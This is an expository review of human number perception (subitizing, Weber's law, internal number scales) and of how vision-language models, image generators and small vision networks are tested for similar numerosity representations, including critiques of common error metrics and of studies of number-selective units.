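# Do neural generative models represent number like the human approximate number system?

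## How people perceive number, and what a model would have to share

Numerosity is the number of items in a set as someone perceives it, such as three cups on a table or what looks like about thirty people in a room. People have to learn written and spoken numbers, such as "30" or "thirty", but nobody has to learn to see that one crowd is much larger than another. Infants, monkeys and birds can see this too. Adults judge sets of up to about four items almost instantly and with almost no errors. Their estimates of larger sets scatter around the true number, and the scatter grows in proportion to that number. Psychologists attribute these estimates to the approximate number system (ANS), a capacity of people and many animals to judge the size of a set without counting.

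Generative AI models, which produce text or images, also make mistakes about how many things there are. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. One part turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which a language model processes together with the question. Asking a VLM how many apples an image shows gives it what psychologists call a naming task, in which the subject sees a set and says how many items it has.

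A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written prompt. Prompting it for seven apples is a production task, in which the subject receives a number and must make a set of that size.

A language model on its own works with text, which it produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Number appears in that text mostly as numerals and number words. The text can also contain something like numerosity, for instance when a user pastes in a shopping list and asks how many items are fruit.

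The question is whether any of these models show the human pattern, and whether the same kind of internal code produces it.

### Subitizing, estimation and counting

In 1871, the English economist William Stanley Jevons described the small range of numbers he could judge reliably at a glance. He threw handfuls of beans across a table and called out, without counting, how many had landed in a small tray. He made no mistakes with up to four beans and few with five, but he was often wrong with six to sixteen.

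In *The Discrimination of Visual Number* (1949), Kaufman, Lord and Reese studied how people judge that one group of coins or trees is larger than another when counting is impossible. Thomas, Phillips and Young (1999) report in *Comparative cognition* that the experimenters showed dots for 200 milliseconds, too short a time to count them. Up to about six dots, people answered accurately, quickly and confidently, which Kaufman's group called subitizing, from the Latin for "sudden". Above six, the answers were slower, less accurate and less confident, which the group called estimation. Later studies put the limit of subitizing at three or four items for most adults.

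When people have as long as they like, they instead count a larger set one item at a time, keeping a running total. Within the subitizing range, each extra item adds some 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time. Beyond it, each item adds about 200 to 400, according to Revkin, Piazza and colleagues in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (2008). A plot of response time against number is therefore almost flat at first, then bends sharply upward near four, where people switch to counting.

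Performance on the two parts of that curve also changes differently with age. Trick, Enns and Brodeur (1996), in *Life Span Changes in Visual Enumeration*, timed five groups of people, with mean ages from 6 to 72, as they told 1 item from 2, 3 from 4, 6 from 7, or 8 from 9. For one to four items, the time added by each extra item fell with age. For six to nine, it was smallest in young adults and larger in both the children and the oldest group. Going through a larger set seems to rely on an ability that matures and then declines, and that is hardly needed for small sets.

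### Weber's law

Estimation follows Weber's law, which the physiologist Ernst Weber first established for sensations. How well people tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them and not on the difference. As a formula:

$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} = w$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in a set, $\Delta N$ is the smallest difference from $N$ that a person can reliably notice, and $w$ is the Weber fraction, which is the same for every $N$. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 needs a difference of 1.5 items to reliably notice a change from 10, so they can reliably tell 10 from 12 but not from 11. At 100 items, they need a difference of 15. A difference of five is therefore easy to notice between 10 and 15 but very hard to notice between 100 and 105.

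The same proportionality, under the name of scalar variability, turns up when people say how many items they see. Let someone estimate sets of one size many times over. The estimates have a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$\sigma = \mathrm{CV} \times \mu$$

where the coefficient of variation, CV, is a constant. With a CV of 0.15, estimates that average 10 have a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of them fall between 8.5 and 11.5. Estimates that average 100 have a standard deviation of 15, and two thirds fall between 85 and 115. The CV and the Weber fraction measure related noise in different tasks, and they come out close without being equal. The adults whom Revkin and colleagues tested had a mean Weber fraction of 0.18 when comparing sets and a mean CV of 0.23 when naming them. (Showing that a CV really is constant takes more statistical care than the formula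 suggests.)

Piazza and Izard (2009), in *How Humans Count*, report that performance depends on the ratio between numbers in adults from Western and remote cultures, children, infants and various animal species, in tasks from simple comparison to approximate arithmetic. Precision varies, however. Infants can tell apart sets in a ratio of 1 to 2, and adults can do so at 7 to 8, according to the 2024 paper *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities*. A ratio of 7 to 8 corresponds to a Weber fraction of about 0.14.

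Thomas and colleagues trained students to tell $n$ dots from $n+1$ in 200-millisecond flashes, with 20 students on each pair. Success declined gradually as the numbers grew. All 20 students learned to tell 4 from 5, eight learned 7 from 8, five learned 8 from 9, and only two learned 10 from 11. Each pair differs by one dot, but the ratio between the numbers falls from 1.25 to 1.10.

Weber's law also has an upper limit. When items are so numerous and close together that they merge into a texture, the smallest noticeable difference grows with the square root of the number, as Fornaciai and Park (2017) explain in *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*. Quadrupling the number of items then only doubles that difference, whereas under Weber's law it would quadruple. A fair comparison between a model and people therefore has to use sets of more than four items that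 are not crowded enough to look like a texture.

### Number, or something that goes with it

*Number As a Primary* (2015) points out that when there are more red apples on a table, they also cover more of it and are more densely packed. Someone who judged only the red area would therefore give larger answers for larger sets and would seem to perceive number.

Experimenters try to separate number from the visual cues that vary with it. Revkin and colleagues held the density of the dots constant in half of their displays and the size of the dots constant in the other half. Neither control is enough alone, because dots of constant size cover more area as their number grows, and if the dots shrink to keep the area constant, their size indicates the number. When both kinds of display are mixed, no single cue is reliable across all of them.

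One argument that people sense number directly comes from adaptation. After someone has looked at a large set for a while, the next set seems to have fewer items than it does, and after a small set the next one seems to have more. The effect does not depend on the items' size, shape, colour or contrast. The debate continues because other visual properties do shift people's estimates, including the arrangement of the items, their distance from the centre of gaze, the contrast of the display and the variety among the items. A model whose count drifts a little when the objects get bigger may therefore still resemble a person, depending on how large the drift is and whether it goes in the same direction as the human one.

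### Two internal scales with the same errors

Weber's law describes how people behave. Psychologists explain that behavior with an internal scale, often called the mental number line, on which the same set produces a slightly different value each time someone sees it. They have two models of this scale.

In the logarithmic model, a set of $N$ items produces a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\ln N$ and a constant standard deviation $w$. This scale is compressed so that equal ratios are equally far apart, and 2 is as far from 4 as 20 is from 40. In the linear model, the mean is $N$, so 20 and 40 are ten times as far apart as 2 and 4, and the standard deviation is $wN$, which grows with the number.

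Suppose a person sees two sets, of $N_1$ and $N_2$ items, and picks the one with the higher internal value. Write $r$ for the ratio $N_2/N_1$, with $N_2$ the larger, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of a correct choice is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r}{\sqrt{2}\,w}\right) \text{ on the logarithmic scale,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-1}{w\sqrt{1+r^2}}\right) \text{ on the linear scale.}$$

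Only the ratio is left in either formula, which is Weber's law. And for ratios near 1, $\ln r$ is close to $r-1$ and $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ is close to $\sqrt{2}$, so the two formulas give almost the same number. With $w = 0.15$:

| Sets compared | Ratio | Correct, logarithmic scale | Correct, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 105 | 1.05 | 59% | 59% |
| 10 and 11, or 100 and 110 | 1.10 | 67% | 67% |
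| 100 and 115 | 1.15 | 75% | 74% |
| 10 and 12, or 100 and 120 | 1.20 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 and 15, or 100 and 150 | 1.50 | 97% | 97% |

No realistic number of trials would separate those columns. Dehaene, in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (2003), doubted that behaviour alone could ever decide between the models. There are theoretical arguments for both, since a linear scale makes it easier to add and subtract, while a logarithmic scale lets a limited number of neurons cover a wide range of numbers.

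Recordings from single neurons gave better evidence. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, trained two rhesus monkeys to look at a set of one to five dots, remember its number for a second, and release a lever when a later display had the same number. They recorded from 352 neurons in the prefrontal cortex during the task. While the first set was on the screen, 131 of them each responded most strongly to a particular number. A neuron that responded most strongly to three dots fired less for two or four, and less still for one or five.

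On a linear axis, the response curves of these neurons were lopsided, with a longer slope toward the high numbers, and they were wider for neurons that responded most to larger numbers. On a logarithmic axis, the curves were nearly symmetrical and about equally wide. A normal curve fitted them better on the logarithmic axis ($r^2$ = 0.89) than on the linear one ($r^2$ = 0.72). The monkeys' choices also fitted better on the logarithmic axis, but by a smaller margin (0.98 against 0.93).

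Dehaene adds that training cannot explain the compression, because the monkeys saw the numbers one to five about equally often and an exact linear code would have served them best. He also points out that the range was narrow and that a power function, another compressed scale, fitted almost as well as a logarithm. So the evidence for a compressed scale is stronger than for a logarithm in particular.

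Neurons with preferred numbers exist in monkeys, people and birds, and the 2020 review *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same Weber-like tuning in all three. But the brain has more than one code for number. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found monkey neurons with no preferred number. Their activity rose or fell steadily as the total increased from 2 items to 32, whatever the items' size, density or colour. These neurons might supply the running sum from which other neurons derive a preference for a particular number, such as four.

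Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) found in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* that sets of dots and written numerals activated separate groups of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe. Neighbouring numbers evoked similar responses when shown as dots, while the code for numerals was categorical.

### One system or two

Proportional error might seem enough to explain subitizing. If the noise shrinks with the number, it may be too small to cause a mistake at two or three items, and subitizing would just be estimation at its most precise.

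Revkin and colleagues tested that idea by asking 18 adults to name the number of dots in sets of 1 to 8 and in sets of 10 to 80 in steps of 10. Under Weber's law, the two series should be equally hard, because the ratio of 10 to 20 is the same as the ratio of 1 to 2. A mask followed the dots and participants had to answer within a second, so they could not count. They trained on both series and received feedback after every trial.

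Participants made almost no errors from 1 to 4, and many from 5 upward. In the series of tens, they already made frequent errors at 20 and 30. The CV averaged 0.05 in the small series and 0.23 in the large one, and it jumped between 4 and 5 but not between 40 and 50. If participants had relied on estimation alone, they would have misnamed three dots about a third of the time and four dots about half the time, assuming a logarithmic scale, their average Weber fraction of 0.18, and that they always gave the label nearest to the internal value.

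Revkin and colleagues conclude that a separate mechanism handles small sets. People have far more practice at naming small sets, but they argue that this would not explain a sudden break between four and five. They also found no correlation between participants' subitizing limits and how well they compared large sets, as one would expect if the mechanisms were separate. However, the subitizing limit hardly varied between people (a mean of 4.38 with a standard deviation of 0.25), which weakens this evidence because any correlation would be hard to detect.

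This evidence rules out a single system that obeys Weber's law from one item upward. In *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024) propose a single system that does not obey the law over that whole range. They treat a scene as a grid of cells, each with or without an object, and ask what the best possible memory of the scene would be if vision could take in only a limited amount of information. They assume that scenes with many objects are rarer than scenes with few, with the frequency of $n$ objects proportional to $1/n^2$. The model penalizes both missing an object and remembering one that was not there. It also limits, in bits, how far looking at a scene can shift the viewer's beliefs from prior expectations based on these frequencies.

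The solution is exact below the ceiling and approximate above it. Scenes with three objects are common and have few possible arrangements, so the viewer can store them perfectly. Scenes with twelve are rare and have many possible arrangements, so the viewer loses or misplaces some of the objects. The viewer's belief that there were $k$ objects is the total probability of all scenes that contain $k$. This calculation produces both subitizing and Weber's law, although the researchers optimised the memory only for the objects' locations.

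The source of the proportional error is easier to see in an earlier model from the same group. In that model, the viewer encodes the number itself, and the standard deviation of the best code is roughly proportional to one over the square root of how often a number occurs. When that frequency is $1/n^2$, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to $n$.

Cheyette and colleagues then tested the account by having 100 people do two tasks. One was to spot where a display of objects had changed, which requires no judgment of number, and the other was to estimate how many objects there were. Performance on the first task predicted performance on the second, and the capacities inferred from the two were practically the same. The account also predicts that a shorter look should shrink the exact range, because people take in less information, and earlier experiments had found this. A mechanism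 with four fixed slots does not obviously explain that effect.

Evidence from the brain does not settle whether small sets have their own mechanism. Fornaciai and Park interpret their recordings of electrical brain activity as a sign of several mechanisms, while a 2021 brain-mapping study reports, in the words of its title, that "topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges". Pelland (2024), in *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention*, regards the cognitive basis of subitizing as still unknown. The two camps agree on the behaviour itself, but if Cheyette and colleagues are right, a clean break after four does not prove that small sets have a special mechanism. A neural network with limited capacity might develop the same break for the same reason if its training data contained far more small numbers than large ones.

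### What would count as a match

A model can share the human behaviour, the human representation, both or neither. Nieder and Miller note that a judgment in the brain may pass through several stages with different scales, so choices that obey Weber's law do not prove that any one stage has a Weber-like code. Similarly, a network might represent number on a compressed scale and still answer exactly, if its readout (the step that turns an internal quantity into an answer) undoes the compression. Or it might represent the count exactly and lose precision in the readout.

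Researchers can record every activation in a network and change any of them, which they can't do in a brain. They have already found units in artificial vision networks that have preferred numbers, much like Nieder and Miller's neurons.

Human number perception supplies five marks to look for in a model:

- There is an exact small range. The model names or produces sets of up to about four almost without error, and the errors then set in abruptly.
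- Above that range the error is proportional. The spread of the answers grows in step with their mean and the CV stays flat. Errors that merely become more common with larger numbers do not meet this test, since nearly any way of miscounting produces them.
- Comparison depends on ratio, so that 10 against 12 is as hard as 100 against 120, and both are much easier than 100 against 102.
- Number is independent of size and spacing, at least as far as it is in people. The count should survive when the objects grow, shrink, spread out or crowd together.
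- The internal scale is compressed, with 2 and 4 about as far apart as 20 and 40. Answers alone cannot establish this one, as the table of the two scales makes plain, and testing it means measuring distances between the model's activations.

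## Telling Weber-law errors from other counting errors

Almost any way of miscounting produces errors that grow with the number, so growing errors alone are not a sign of an approximate number system. Three simple systems illustrate the different ways errors can grow.

### Three ways to miscount

An estimator that obeys Weber's law with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 gives answers with a standard deviation of 0.6 for 4 objects and 15 for 100.

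A detector looks for each object separately and misses each one with probability 0.1, whatever happens to the others. Out of $N$ objects it finds $0.9N$ on average, and the binomial distribution gives the standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3\sqrt{N}$$

At 4 objects this is 0.6, the same as for the estimator, but at 100 it is only 3. Independent misses average out over a large set, whereas the estimator's error scales the whole count up or down.

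A system might also answer "four" for every set. Its errors would grow with the number of objects, from 1 at five objects to 96 at a hundred, even though its answers never vary.

These differences are easiest to see on logarithmic axes. The estimator has $\sigma = 0.15\mu$. The detector has $\mu = 0.9N$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.09N$, so $\sigma^2 = 0.1\mu$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{estimator: } \log\sigma = \log 0.15 + \log\mu \qquad \text{detector: } \log\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\mu$$

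The slope of log spread against log mean answer is 1 for the estimator and one half for the detector. From 4 objects to 100, the number grows 25-fold. The estimator's spread also grows 25-fold, while the detector's grows fivefold. The system that always outputs "four" has no slope, because its spread is zero, which has no logarithm, and its mean answer never changes.

### The slope test

Psychologists fit this line to people's answers. In *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, Cordes, Gelman and colleagues had eight adults press a key a given number of times, between 2 and 32, as fast as they could. Participants said "the" at every press so that they could not count. Some also did the task while counting aloud, where people have a small chance of skipping or repeating a number at each step, much like the detector's chance of missing an object.

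The researchers regressed the logarithm of the CV instead of that of the standard deviation, which lowers every slope by 1. Estimation should then give a slope of 0, and miscounting a slope of −0.5. The mean slope was −0.06 when participants said "the", −0.51 when they counted aloud in full, and −0.69 when they counted aloud in tens.

People and animals do not always follow Weber's law closely. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, re-examined a textbook example of the law, in which two rats had to press a lever 4, 8, 16 or 24 times. The spread of responses grew with the mean to the power 0.48 in one rat and 0.55 in the other, close to the 0.5 expected if each press added independent noise. The paper also cites two human observers with exponents of 0.71 and 0.75 for sets of 10 to 400. However, *Sources of noise during accumulation of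 evidence* found that proportional noise fitted rats' judgments of numbers of flashes better than square-root noise. A model with an exponent of 0.75 is therefore not clearly less human-like than one with an exponent of 1.

Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, applied the test to VLMs and image generators. For each kind of object, they collected up to 50 answers or pictures per number from 1 to 10. They excluded small numbers on which a model made no errors, and counted a slope as scalar variability if it did not differ significantly from 1. The slopes that met this criterion ranged from 0.82 to 1.23.

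The range is too short for this test to be very informative. Between 5 and 10 objects, the estimator's spread doubles and the detector's grows 1.4-fold, whereas between 5 and 100 they grow 20-fold and 4.5-fold. If a model is exact up to four, only the six numbers from 5 to 10 are left for the regression. With 50 normally distributed answers per number, the 95% interval around the fitted slope is about ±0.5. With 20 answers, the fewest that Testolin's group accepted, it is about ±0.8, and the test would usually fail to distinguish a detector with a true slope of one half from an estimator.

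Dropping the error-free numbers can also distort the slope. The standard deviation of 50 answers is either zero or at least 0.14, which is its value when a single answer is off by one. So where errors are rare, a small number either drops out or enters with too much spread, which flattens the line. Leaving out a small exact range makes sense for naming tasks, since people name small numbers exactly. But the key-pressing participants had the same CV from 2 to 5 as for larger targets, so it is less clear that a production task should leave those numbers out.

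A non-significant slope in the CV may only mean that there were too few data to detect one. Gallistel (2009), in *The Importance of Proving the Null*, argues that conventional statistics cannot support a hypothesis of no difference, but that a Bayesian analysis can, by weighing it against a stated alternative. *In How Many Ways is the Approximate Number System Associated with Exact Calculation?* reports a mean CV slope of 0.145 in a group of 162 children, which was significantly different from zero. In a group of 40 children the slope was 0.072, which was not significant but would just have reached significance with 162 children. The paper interprets both results as scalar variability.

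A stricter test is to fit both proportional and square-root noise to the same answers and compare how well each explains them, as the study of rats and flashes did.

### What accuracy and error scores hide

Three simpler scores are common in work on models. Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that are exactly right. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the answer and the true number. Relative error, also called normalised absolute error, divides each distance by the true number before averaging. Here are two of them for the three systems, with the estimator rounding to whole numbers:

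| Objects | Exact, estimator | Exact, detector | Relative error, estimator | Relative error, detector | Relative error, always "four" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 11% | 7% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Accuracy doesn't measure how far off the wrong answers are. At 100 objects the detector is almost never exactly right, although the spread of its answers is a fifth of the estimator's. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested models on counting letters and words in sequences of 10 to 100. When they did not count step by step, the GPT and Gemini models often missed the exact number but stayed close to it.

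Mean absolute error depends mostly on the largest sets. The estimator is off by about 0.4 at 4 objects and by 12 at 100, so an average over both is a poor measure of accuracy on small numbers. A few extremely large answers can also dominate the average, so Hou and colleagues counted every error above 512 as 512.

Relative error makes errors on small and large sets comparable, and researchers often justify it by Weber's law, but it mixes consistent bias with random spread. The detector undercounts by a tenth on average at every number, so its relative error is constant, as if it obeyed Weber's law, even though its spread grows with the square root of the number.

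The score is also lopsided, because an undercount adds an error of at most 1, while an overcount can add any amount. On sets of 1 to 10, a system that always says "two" scores 0.61. Random guesses between 1 and 20 score 2.38, and Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2025) used them as the baseline in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*. A model can therefore beat that baseline without responding to number at all. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, found the same problem when they asked image generators for 12 to 30 objects. Always drawing sixteen would give a relative error of 0.27, while two simulated estimators that follow the request score 0.25 and 0.38. Yue and Vance instead check whether a larger request yields more objects from the same starting noise.

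Some researchers average the error over wrong answers only, which hides how often a model is wrong. In *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that was right 78% of the time had a larger average absolute error on its wrong answers (25.0) than one that was right 16% of the time (21.4).

In their 2025 paper, Testolin's group replaced the slope test with a comparison to an ideal human observer, who makes no errors up to four and has a Weber fraction of 0.15 above that. They tabulated how often a model gave each answer to each number and correlated this table with the observer's. This compares the whole pattern of answers, but it doesn't distinguish models very sharply. A model that named the right number only 37% of the time still reached a correlation of 0.85, and the highest for any model was 0.93.

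### Where the spread comes from in a network

Unlike a person, a network with no random step always gives the same answer to the same picture. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but this randomness enters when they choose words, not when they process the picture, and researchers can switch it off. The spread in a model's answers therefore comes largely from the experimenter varying the pictures, the wording of the question or, for image generators, the random seed that sets the starting noise.

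Experiments on people also use a different picture on each trial, so a human CV contains both differences between pictures and noise within the person. A deterministic model's CV contains only the differences between pictures, and these can imitate Weber's law. Suppose that the detector misses nothing in half of the pictures and misses each object with probability 0.2 in the other half, perhaps because those are more cluttered. It still misses a tenth of the objects overall. But if $p$ is the chance of a miss in a given picture, the variance now has two parts:

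$$\sigma^2 = N\,\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] + N^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = 0.08N + 0.01N^2$$

The second part grows with the square of the number, so for large sets the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to the number. It is 0.7 at 4 objects and 10.4 at 100, which gives a log-log slope of 0.84. That is within the range the 2024 study accepted as scalar variability, even though this system has no approximate number sense. The slope depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the model. A fair comparison would show people and models the same pictures, and show people each picture several times to measure their own noise.

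With image generators, counting the objects in the pictures adds another source of spread. Yue and Vance report that in clean test pictures with a known number of objects, the object detector Grounding DINO gave the exact count for 85% of pictures with 12 objects and 40% of pictures with 30. It also found fewer objects in one generator's pictures when the prompt asked for twenty-five than when it asked for twelve, although people saw larger crowds. Even people's final counts of the same generated crowd differed by about 12% on average between two studies, which is not small compared with a human CV of 0.15.

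To study written numbers, Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, put each of 26 numbers into the same five sentences and measured how much the internal activations of three language models varied between sentences. Weber's law predicts that this spread grows in proportion to the number (an exponent of 1), but it shrank slightly as the numbers grew (a negative exponent). The spread correlated strongly with how common a number is in text ($\rho$ = 0.84), and Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers occur in more varied contexts. Cacioli acknowledges that the spread is a proxy for noise, and it reflects the effect of the surrounding words more than noise.

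### Options, round numbers and caps

The form of the answer can change the pattern of errors even in people. In *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers*, set size explained over 86% of the variance in the standard deviation when people estimated freely, but less than 22% when they marked their estimate on a number line.

Multiple-choice questions can make an estimator look as if it counts. Fu and colleagues gave VLMs twelve options: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. An estimator with a CV of 0.15 that sees 18 objects would say exactly 18 only 15% of the time if it could give any number, but 88% of the time if it had to pick the nearest option, because the neighbouring options are far away. Someone who identifies one to four objects perfectly and estimates larger numbers would score about 88% over the whole test. The best of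 the seven VLMs scored 84%, so even a high score on this test is not evidence of exact counting.

Round numbers distort the spread in a different way. Testolin's group found in 2025 that multiples of ten are unusually common in the captions of two large image datasets used to train models. Suppose a model has an internal standard deviation of 1 and rounds every answer to the nearest ten. Its answers to 20 objects would have almost no spread, while its answers to 25 would split between 20 and 30, with a standard deviation of 5. A regression through such points would depend on which numbers the experimenter chose.

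An upper limit on answers reduces their spread near the top of the range. If the estimator cannot answer above 100, all its overestimates of 100 objects become 100, and its CV for that number falls from 0.15 to about 0.09. In *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense*, people's CV was constant only after the researchers left out the one to five largest targets, probably because participants could put at most 254 dots on the screen.

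Revkin and colleagues let participants answer only in tens from 10 to 80. The CV was 0.28 at 30 dots and 0.11 at 80. Testolin and McClelland simulated an estimator with a constant CV under the same restriction. The simulation produced a similar rise and fall in CV, but it fit the data acceptably only when they assumed that people judge density instead of number in crowded displays.

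## Number-sensitive units in small vision networks

A network's answers can imitate Weber's law for several reasons, so researchers have also looked inside networks for counterparts of the number neurons in monkeys and people. They examine single units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one value, its activation. Between 2012 and 2021, several groups reported units that respond to number in small vision networks not trained to count, and even in untrained networks. Some concluded that a number sense needs no teaching. Later experiments suggest that these units contribute little to how well a network judges number.

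### A network that only reconstructs images

Stoianov and Zorzi built an early example in 2012, a network that learned without labels to encode small black-and-white images in its internal layers and reconstruct them. According to *Numerosity discrimination in deep neural networks* (Testolin, Zou and McClelland, 2020), each image showed 1 to 32 white rectangles, whose total area varied independently of their number. The network had a layer of 80 units followed by one of 400.

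The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that after training on 51,200 images, some units responded to number and others to size. The activation of the number units changed steadily as the number grew, with no preferred number. The monkey neurons that Roitman's group recorded responded in the same way.

Stoianov and Zorzi then trained a linear classifier on the deepest layer to compare numbers. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that its performance had the same signature as that of people and animals. Only this last step used information about which images had more objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. So the result does not show that the network could judge the number of unfamiliar objects.

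### How a unit qualifies as number-tuned

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, used a network that had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories by their main object. It classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. The researchers removed the part that picks the category and gave the rest of the network 336 pictures of dots.

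The pictures covered 16 numbers (1, 2 and every even number up to 30), with seven pictures of each number in each of three styles. In the first style, the dots were all about the same size. In the second, total area and density were the same for every number. The third used mixed shapes and, for sets of more than four items, kept the outline around the whole set constant.

For each of the 37,632 units in the final layer, Nasr and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average activation differs between groups of pictures by more than chance would explain. A unit qualified as number-selective if it met two conditions:

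- Its activation differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01).
- Neither the style of the picture nor the combination of style and number had a significant effect.

Of all the units, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified, and 78% of these preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6.

To test whether the units were useful, the researchers trained a small network on the units' activations alone to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' responses to their preferred numbers were 91% as strong as on correct trials.

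Nasr and colleagues also argue that the network did not need units whose activation steadily rises or falls with number, like those reported in 2012. They found that such units made up 0.5% of the final layer, and that removing them from the last three layers lowered accuracy only from 81% to 77%. But they counted a unit as steadily changing only if it preferred 1 or 30 and its responses fitted a straight line reasonably well. A unit whose activation falls along a curve as dots are added also peaks at 1, and about a third of the tuned units (1,243) preferred 1 or 30. Some of these may therefore have been steadily changing units.

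### Why the curves look Weber-like

Suppose a unit prefers 8 dots and responds equally to 4 and 16. On a linear axis, 4 is four steps from 8 and 16 is eight, so the unit's tuning curve stretches out to the right. On a logarithmic axis, both are a factor of two away, so the curve is symmetric. A unit that prefers 16 and responds equally to 8 and 32 has a curve twice as wide on the linear axis but just as wide on the logarithmic one. When all the units follow this pattern, the curves for 8 and 16 overlap as much as those for 16 and 32, so how easily the network can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio.

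The curves in the 2019 network were close to this ideal. Their width grew with the preferred number on a linear axis (r = 0.96) but showed no significant trend on a logarithmic axis (r = 0.20). Normal curves also fitted them better on the logarithmic axis than on the linear one. Square-root and cube-root axes did about as well as the logarithmic axis, much as a power function had for the monkey neurons.

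### Networks without training

In 2021, Kim and colleagues reported number-selective units with Weber-like tuning in networks with random weights. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), these units' responses were enough to perform a number comparison task, even when the total area or size of the dots was misleading. A figure from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) shows one way to make an untrained network, by randomly shuffling the trained weights of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their learned arrangement.

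Kim's team traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activation steadily rises or falls with number. A made-up example illustrates how adding two such units can produce a peak. Let one activation rise as $N/(N+2)$ and the other fall as $18/(N+18)$, so that both level off at large numbers. Their sum is

$$\frac{N}{N+2} + \frac{18}{N+18}$$

The summed response peaks at 1.5 for 6 dots and falls to 1.4 at 2 and 18 dots and 1.28 at 1 and 36. Since 2 and 18 are both a factor of three from 6, and 1 and 36 are both a factor of six, the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic axis. Weber-like tuning can therefore come from adding responses that level off. The rising input need not be a response to number, since a response to the total length of the dots' edges might produce the same tuning.

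To measure the precision of an untrained network, Testolin and colleagues gave the 2012 design random weights and trained a classifier on its deepest layer to judge whether an image had more than 8 objects, or more than 16. The Weber fraction was about 1.6, close to the 1.5 they estimated for newborns. By their formula, a classifier this imprecise would correctly judge that 16 objects are more than 8 only 67% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of the random weights from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the Weber fraction to 4.55.

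Training the network to reconstruct images, over 2.8 million image presentations, lowered its Weber fraction to between 0.2 and 0.4. The Weber fraction fell quickly at first and then slowly, as it does in children. At 0.3, the classifier would tell 16 objects from 8 about 99% of the time. Training therefore makes a large difference, even though it uses no number labels.

In the account by Cheyette's group, the proportional error described by Weber's law depends on large numbers being rare. But Testolin and colleagues found that the law held even in networks trained on images in which all numbers from 1 to 32 were equally common. These networks were also slightly more precise than those trained on images in which small numbers were much more common. A network's structure may therefore be enough to produce Weber-like errors.

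Untrained networks may respond to quantities that vary with number rather than to number itself. Testolin and colleagues suggest that random weights could pass on a signal that varies with total area, item size or density, and in preliminary tests their networks did well only when number varied together with such quantities. Kim's tests, in which area and size were misleading, are evidence against this explanation. Cho (2026), in *Multiple numerical representations within single units of deep neural networks*, notes that units selective for the ratio or difference between two numbers can also arise without training. If random weights produce units for all these quantities, finding some for number is weak evidence of a sense specific to number.

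### What happens with more test pictures

Zhang and Wu repeated the 2019 analysis by Nasr's group with more pictures. With 20 pictures instead of seven for each combination of number and style, only about 2% of the units qualified as number-sensitive, and with 80 none did. In an untrained network, 12.8% of the units qualified with seven pictures, more than in the trained one, and their tuning curves also resembled those of monkey neurons. Zhang and Wu concluded that the small sample had misled Nasr's group.

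Chance doesn't explain the original result, though. If activations had nothing to do with number, about 1% of the units would pass at p < 0.01, but 9.6% did. A unit also had to show no significant effect of style, and a small sample can easily miss an effect. With more pictures, the test picks up weaker effects of dot size or spacing, and fewer units pass. The units probably did respond to number, or to something correlated with it, but they also responded to other properties. Gallistel's warning about non-significant results applies here. It may also apply to number neurons in monkeys, since Nasr and colleagues took their test and their number of pictures from the monkey experiments.

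Zhang and Wu then trained the same kind of network to classify number directly. It classified 95.6% of new pictures correctly, and 68.4% of its units qualified as number-selective. About 60% still qualified with 100 pictures per combination. But when the objects varied 50% more in size than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and no units qualified with 100 pictures per combination.

Accuracy stayed high for 1, 2 and 4 objects, which looks like subitizing, but an estimator with no special range for small sets would also do best on these numbers. The network could only answer 1, 2 or a larger even number, so the small options were far apart in ratio.

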